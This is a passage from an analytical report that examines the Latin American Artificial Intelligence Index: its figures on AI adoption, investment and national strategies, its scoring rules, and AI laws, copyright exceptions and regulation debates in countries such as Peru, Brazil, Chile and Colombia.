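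TeleSemana doesn't give the survey, year or countries behind these percentages, which limits their use. Countries define small firms differently and survey businesses in different years, and AI use is changing so fast that surveys from 2023 and 2025 are hardly comparable. The regional figures may also be too high if only countries with good statistics offices have data, because those countries tend to be richer.

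The three groups leave out microenterprises, which have only a handful of workers each and make up most of the region's firms. A business survey would probably record even lower AI use among them. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement may not think of the shop as using AI, and a manager may not know that staff are using free tools. A survey would also count both a bank that runs its fraud detection on AI and a bank with one trial project as users.

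The drop from large firms to small ones is still credible because it fits what else is known about the region. Larger firms can spread the cost of software and specialists over more sales, and they are more likely to have digital records. *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial* (Belaich, 2026) quotes José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, the head of ECLAC, making a similar point at the 2026 launch. He said that firms need data, skilled people and management ability, as well as access to tools, to turn AI into productivity.

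### Downloads and web visits

The region looks much stronger in use by the general public. It accounts for 15 to 20 percent of global downloads of generative AI apps, about twice its 8.8 percent share of world population, and ranks third among world regions. It also accounts for 14 percent of visits to AI websites, more than its share of internet users, according to CEPAL's page on the 2025 edition.

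These download numbers are good evidence that people in the region know about AI tools and want to try them, but poor evidence that they use them productively. Someone who deletes an app the next day counts the same as someone who uses it for work every morning. Downloads also peak when a population is first taking up an app, so a country where most people installed ChatGPT two years ago will have fewer new downloads than one where they are installing it now.

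The world total may also be incomplete. App analysts usually count downloads from Apple's and Google's stores, and Google's store does not operate in China. Leaving out most phones in China raises every other region's share.

Web visits are a better measure because they capture repeated use, but a visit to cheat on homework counts the same as a visit to draft a contract. The heaviest business use may not appear in the data, because when a company builds a model into its own software, its employees and customers use AI without visiting an AI website or opening an AI app.

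The country results suggest that high public use of AI does not always come with high business use. Peru had the most visits to AI websites per internet user in 2025, but Uruguay led in business use among firms of every size in 2026. The foreword to the 2025 edition blurs this difference when it describes the region's 15 to 20 percent share of downloads as a share of the "global market" for AI applications. Market share normally means a share of spending, and the region's is probably smaller because it has many free users and lower incomes.

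### Investment

The 19 countries in the 2025 edition produced 6.6 percent of the world's GDP but received 1.12 percent of its AI investment. They would need almost six times as much investment to match their share of the world economy, and almost eight times as much to match their share of its population. The 2025 report's two forewords give different sizes for the gap. CENIA's says the region's investment relative to GDP per head is a sixth of the world average, but that figure agrees with the shares above only if total GDP is used. ECLAC's cites another study, in which the region invests a quarter of what its economic weight would suggest.

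No country in the region reaches the world average for AI investment, although the 2025 report records significant increases in Brazil and Costa Rica. That average is far above what most countries attract because the United States receives most of the world's private AI investment. Many rich countries would fall below it too. A comparison with other middle-income regions would better show how much of the shortfall is particular to Latin America.

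Investment totals depend heavily on a few large deals. Only six of the 19 countries had a unicorn in 2025, and in a small country one successful start-up can multiply the national figure in a single year. The totals also exclude much of what ordinary firms spend on AI, because subscriptions and cloud bills are running costs rather than investments in AI companies.

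## National strategies and AI laws

The index's staff and consultants assign most of the governance scores by reading national AI strategies, laws and the membership lists of international bodies. For the strategies, ECLAC's team also surveyed governments and then confirmed its findings with a contact in each country.

### What earns points

Soto and colleagues list the scoring rules for strategies in the 2025 annex. An item scores 0 if the strategy lacks it.

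| Item | Part of the points | All 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 50 if in preparation | Officially adopted |
| Age | 33.3 for 2019–2021, 66.7 for 2022–2023 | Adopted in 2024 or 2025 |
| Who wrote it | 33.3 for an office, 66.7 for a ministry | The presidency |
| Update | 50 if under way | Done, or planned with a date |
| Budget | 50 if it mentions one | States the amount |
| Action plan | – | Mentions a plan or roadmap |
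| Gender | – | Includes a gender perspective |
| Sustainability | – | Includes environmental considerations |

These items have equal weight, so stating a budget counts as much as including a gender perspective, and each adds at most 0.8 points to a country's total score. A country gets the same score for announcing the date of an update as for completing the update.

Countries earn further points for having a body responsible for AI policy and for involving the public in writing the strategy. The index measures international participation by whether a country has joined multilateral AI initiatives and two technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one on AI and one on information security and privacy. Agreements within Latin America don't count, because nearly every country has signed them.

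ILIA scores AI laws under an item called "legal initiative". A country gets 0 points if it has none, 50 for a plan or draft and 100 if it "has" one. According to the annex, the item covers both bills and enacted laws, so it is unclear whether a bill before congress earns 50 or 100. The item was called "risk mitigation" in 2024, but since 2025 the score has not depended on a law's content, so a law that restricts dangerous uses of AI earns the same score as one that only promotes the industry.

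This kind of coding takes few resources, and outsiders can check much of it, but it doesn't measure whether anyone follows the rules. For example, a coder who read only Buenos Aires's law would have recorded a safeguard on live facial recognition, because the law required oversight. In 2022, a Buenos Aires court struck down the city's use of the technology, partly because that oversight was not working.

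### From nine strategies to seventeen

In the 2025 edition, nine of the 19 countries had a national AI strategy: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Peru and Uruguay. They averaged 77 points on vision and institutions, while the other ten averaged about two.

Mexico scored 87.5 on international participation and 64.2 on regulation, but only 36.8 on governance overall. Given the index's weights, it must have scored about 0 on vision and institutions. The same calculation gives El Salvador about 19 points on that measure, probably because it had set up an AI agency but had no strategy.

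TeleSemana reports that 85 percent of the 20 countries in the 2026 index have a strategy. That is 17 countries, eight more than in 2025, but part of the increase probably comes from a broader definition. CEPAL's 2025 report counts nine countries with a strategy and seven without one. The other three were presumably still writing theirs, and the report names Panama and Venezuela as having efforts under way. If the 2026 figure includes drafts, the comparable number for 2025 is 12 and the real increase is five, which could include Trinidad and Tobago, the new member.

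The total scores also point towards a broader definition that includes drafts. Under the 2025 rules, even a bare new strategy from a minor government office would add roughly 1.5 points to a country's total. Panama's total rose by only 0.4 points in 2026 and Jamaica's by 0.8, so neither seems likely to have adopted one. In that case, there could be 17 adopted strategies only if eight of the remaining nine candidates (Bolivia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Paraguay, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela) had one by October 2026. The 2025 edition used information from May 2025, so all but Trinidad and Tobago would have had less than a year and a half to adopt theirs. Losses in other parts of the score could have hidden a new strategy in Panama or Jamaica, but the inclusion of drafts is a simpler explanation.

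About three of the eight additional strategies probably come from the change in counting. The other five or so would reflect real activity, though some of those may also be unfinished.

### Strategies without money

In its 2025 executive summary, CEPAL describes AI governance in the region as "many plans, little action" and reports that only a few countries had allocated budgets. El Español reports that in 2026 only Brazil and Colombia had budgets for their strategies. Corvalán writes in his summary of the 2026 edition that strategies are advancing faster than their funding.

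Brazil's AI budget is much larger than Colombia's, even per person. Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 lists about 23 billion reais (around US$4 billion, or roughly US$19 per person), much of it from existing science funds and loans to companies. Colombia's national AI policy lists about 479 billion pesos (around US$115 million, or roughly US$2 per person) up to 2030.

TeleSemana describes the funding for both Colombia's and Brazil's AI plans as far below spending in leading countries. This fits Colombia better than Brazil. Brazil's plan is more than twice the €1.5 billion Spain announced for its 2024 AI strategy, although it amounts to less per person.

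On the budget item, a government gets full points for naming a sum in its strategy, even if it never spends the money, and none for AI research it funds through its science ministry's ordinary budget. The finding that only two countries have funded their strategies is therefore about what the strategies contain, and public spending on AI is probably more widespread than it suggests.

### Data protection, cybersecurity and standards

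In 2025, eleven of the 19 countries had both an up-to-date data protection law and an authority to enforce it. Most modelled their rules on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The team started from a database kept by the law firm DLA Piper and checked it against the laws. An authority counts only if it covers the whole economy rather than a single sector such as banking.

The coding rules count a law as fully in force only if no bill to replace it is pending. Costa Rica has a data protection law, but the team scored the country on the basis of a pending reform meant to bring the law closer to European standards. The rule can therefore put a country that is updating its law at a disadvantage to one that leaves an outdated law unchanged.

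For cybersecurity, the index uses the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. According to CEPAL's report, 18 of the 19 countries score above 60, apparently because of their legislation, but most lack the specialists and institutions to deal with attacks. The legal part of the Global Cybersecurity Index also gives credit for data protection laws, so a country with such a law can earn points for it twice.

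The report describes the region's role in writing international standards as a "regional silence". Yet international participation has the highest average of the three parts of governance, at 64.5, compared with 53.1 for regulation and 37.5 for vision and institutions. The scores are high because countries earn points for being an observer on an ISO committee or signing a declaration, even if their experts didn't help to draft a standard. Peru's score of 100 and Chile's 62.5 therefore don't show that Peru has more influence over global AI rules.

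### Environmental rules for data centres

The index also scores environmental sustainability under the heading of regulation, although much of what it measures there is not regulation. One item is the share of a country's data centres with a recognised environmental certificate. A centre with a major certificate, such as ISO 50001 for energy management, counts as one, and a centre with only a lesser certificate counts as half. A country with ten centres, two with major certificates and one with a lesser one, therefore has a share of 25 percent.

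The team then multiplies the share by 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how developed the country's data centre industry is. Colombia keeps its full 34.3 percent because its industry is mature, while Ecuador's 61.5 percent drops to about 31 because its industry is still developing. CEPAL's report lists Ecuador as having the region's highest share in one passage and the Dominican Republic in another.

Companies choose whether to seek these certificates, so the item measures business practice more than law. Another item measures the share of electricity generated from renewables. It is named for "non-conventional" renewables, a term that usually excludes large dams, but its definition includes hydropower. This helps the score of Paraguay, which gets all its electricity from dams but has no official guidelines for sustainable data centres.

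One ILIA item scores national digital plans from 0 to 100 on how fully they address sustainability. Five countries (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and the Dominican Republic) list data processing in their green taxonomies, which are official classifications of environmentally sustainable activities. A listing can help a data centre get green finance, but it imposes no duties.

In its report, CEPAL recommends both faster permits for data centres and stronger environmental conditions. These goals can conflict because checking a project's water and energy use takes time. Setting clear standards in advance would help with both.

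### Five countries' laws and policies

Of the five countries below, only Peru and El Salvador have passed a law specifically on AI. The entries for Brazil and Chile describe their bills as of the end of 2025, and the status of either bill may have changed since.

| Country | Instrument | Status | Approach | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law 31814 of 2023 and its regulations of September 2025 | In force; regulations took effect in January 2026 | Promotion and risk tiers | The government's digital transformation secretariat |
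| El Salvador | Law promoting AI and technologies, 2025 | In force | Promotion | National AI agency |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then before the Chamber of Deputies | Risk tiers and individual rights | Data protection authority with sector regulators |
| Chile | Government bill of May 2024 | Passed by the Chamber of Deputies in October 2025, then before the Senate | Risk tiers | Data protection agency |
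| Colombia | National AI policy (CONPES 4144), February 2025 | Adopted, but not a law | Principles and public programmes | No enforcer; the planning department monitors progress |

Peru's law mostly stated principles until the government issued the regulations. These ban some uses of AI and place duties on high-risk ones, such as systems that affect access to jobs or credit. The duties take effect sector by sector over several years. The regulations do not have their own scale of fines, so penalties depend largely on other laws, such as those on data and consumer protection.

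If the index's coders counted Peru's 2023 AI law as an existing law, Peru already had full points for its legal initiative before any of the detailed duties applied, so its score would not reflect most of this change.

El Salvador's law, by contrast, sets up an agency to promote AI and protects developers of open-source models from liability when other people misuse them. Under the index's rules, it counts as much as Peru's law.

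Brazil's bill is the most demanding of the five. The Senate's version bans some uses, requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, and gives people the right to an explanation and to human review of certain decisions. Fines can reach 50 million reais or 2 percent of a company's revenue. Chile's bill also sorts systems by risk, but the government that proposed it left office in March 2026. The intended enforcer is Chile's new data protection agency, and the law that creates it was not due to take effect until December 2026.

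Colombia's policy commits ministries to a list of actions but places no duties on companies. It could still have more practical effect than an unenforced law because it assigns tasks and money to named public bodies.

Directorio Legislativo's *Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2026) covers 19 countries and territories surveyed in January 2026. It maps government measures separately from legislation and distinguishes binding rules from strategies and recommendations. ILIA would be more useful to lawmakers if it similarly distinguished laws from bills.

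### Copyright and the training of local models

TeleSemana reports that the 2026 edition of the index criticises the region's lack of specific rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. Training a language model involves copying huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright, so developers need either permission or a legal exception. According to the index, the lack of rules limits the training of local models and makes them more expensive.

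The example is Latam-GPT, an open regional language model led by CENIA. Its developers obtained data through agreements with the institutions that hold it, which gave the project a clear right to use the material but limited how much they could collect. The edition proposes rules that meet the needs of research.

All five of the index's comparison countries have copyright exceptions for text and data mining. Germany, Spain, Estonia and Portugal follow a 2019 EU directive that lets research organisations mine works to which they have lawful access. Anyone else with lawful access may also do so unless the rights holder objects. Singapore has allowed copying for computational analysis, including by companies, since 2021.

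The lack of a copyright exception probably puts local developers at a disadvantage. A large foreign company can train its models where the law is more permissive and then sell them in Latin America, while a university in Santiago or Bogotá has to negotiate for each collection. But it is hard to tell how much copyright held Latam-GPT back, because computing power and money are also scarce. CENIA also has an interest in the issue, since it leads both the index and Latam-GPT, which would benefit from an exception.

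Writers and publishers reasonably object that a broad exception would let companies profit from their work without paying. The Brazilian Senate's bill allows data mining by research and cultural institutions without commercial aims, but requires commercial developers to pay rights holders. Chile's government included a broader exception in its 2024 bill. A research exception would cover most of what Latam-GPT needs, and the case for it is much stronger than the case for free commercial use.

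### Whether regulation comes too early

In their foreword to the 2025 edition, CENIA's Álvaro Soto and Rodrigo Durán complain that the region moves slowly on open data, "often prioritizing regulatory debates" that may hinder useful technology. In ECLAC's foreword, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs asks countries to adopt AI faster while ensuring its ethical use, and does not warn about regulatory debates.

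One argument for CENIA's position is that legislators and officials have limited time, and working on an AI bill leaves them less of it for opening public data or training teachers. Uncertainty about future rules can also discourage investors. A government that struggles to enforce its existing laws may gain little from a long new one copied from Europe. CEPAL warns in its report that rules designed in North America and Europe may not suit the region.

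The index offers little evidence that regulation has slowed AI in the region. Few binding AI rules applied there in 2025, so they can hardly explain its low investment or its shortage of computers. Brazil debated the most demanding bill of the five while increasing its investment in AI, and its regulation score was the highest in the region, followed by Chile's. Richer countries with stronger institutions tend to both regulate and invest more, so this doesn't show that regulation helps, but it does suggest that debating it does little harm.

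At the 2026 launch, Gintersdorfer, the EU's ambassador, emphasized rights more. She asked how to guarantee that AI truly serves people and called a rights-centred approach "a political definition" rather than a utopia. She also mentioned Europe's progress on regulation and acknowledged that writing rules for AI is difficult. TeleSemana does not report that she urged Latin American countries to adopt binding rules, but her remarks support an argument for them, because if protecting people is a political choice, it should not depend on what each company is willing to do.

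In 2019, Buenos Aires police held a man for six days after the facial recognition system flagged him because of an error in a database of wanted people. Someone flagged this way can't inspect the system or choose a competitor's. A duty to test the system and check its data beforehand could have prevented the mistake, but a court can't enforce such a duty without a law.

Human rights advocates do not support every AI law, however. *Regulación de la IA en América Latina* (Rizzo, 2026), an article on the regional news site NODAL, presents both corporate pressure and criminal-law responses as threats to human rights. Legislatures often find it easier to create new crimes than to set up a competent regulator. But vague offences can criminalise satire or journalism, and they do not correct faulty systems such as inaccurate credit scoring.

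The two sides are closer on some points than the foreword suggests. A narrow law could require testing and human review for systems that decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a police visit, and leave most other uses alone. It would place few burdens on a start-up that makes translation software. Its success would depend on giving the regulator enough staff and money, which most of the region's AI strategies also lack.
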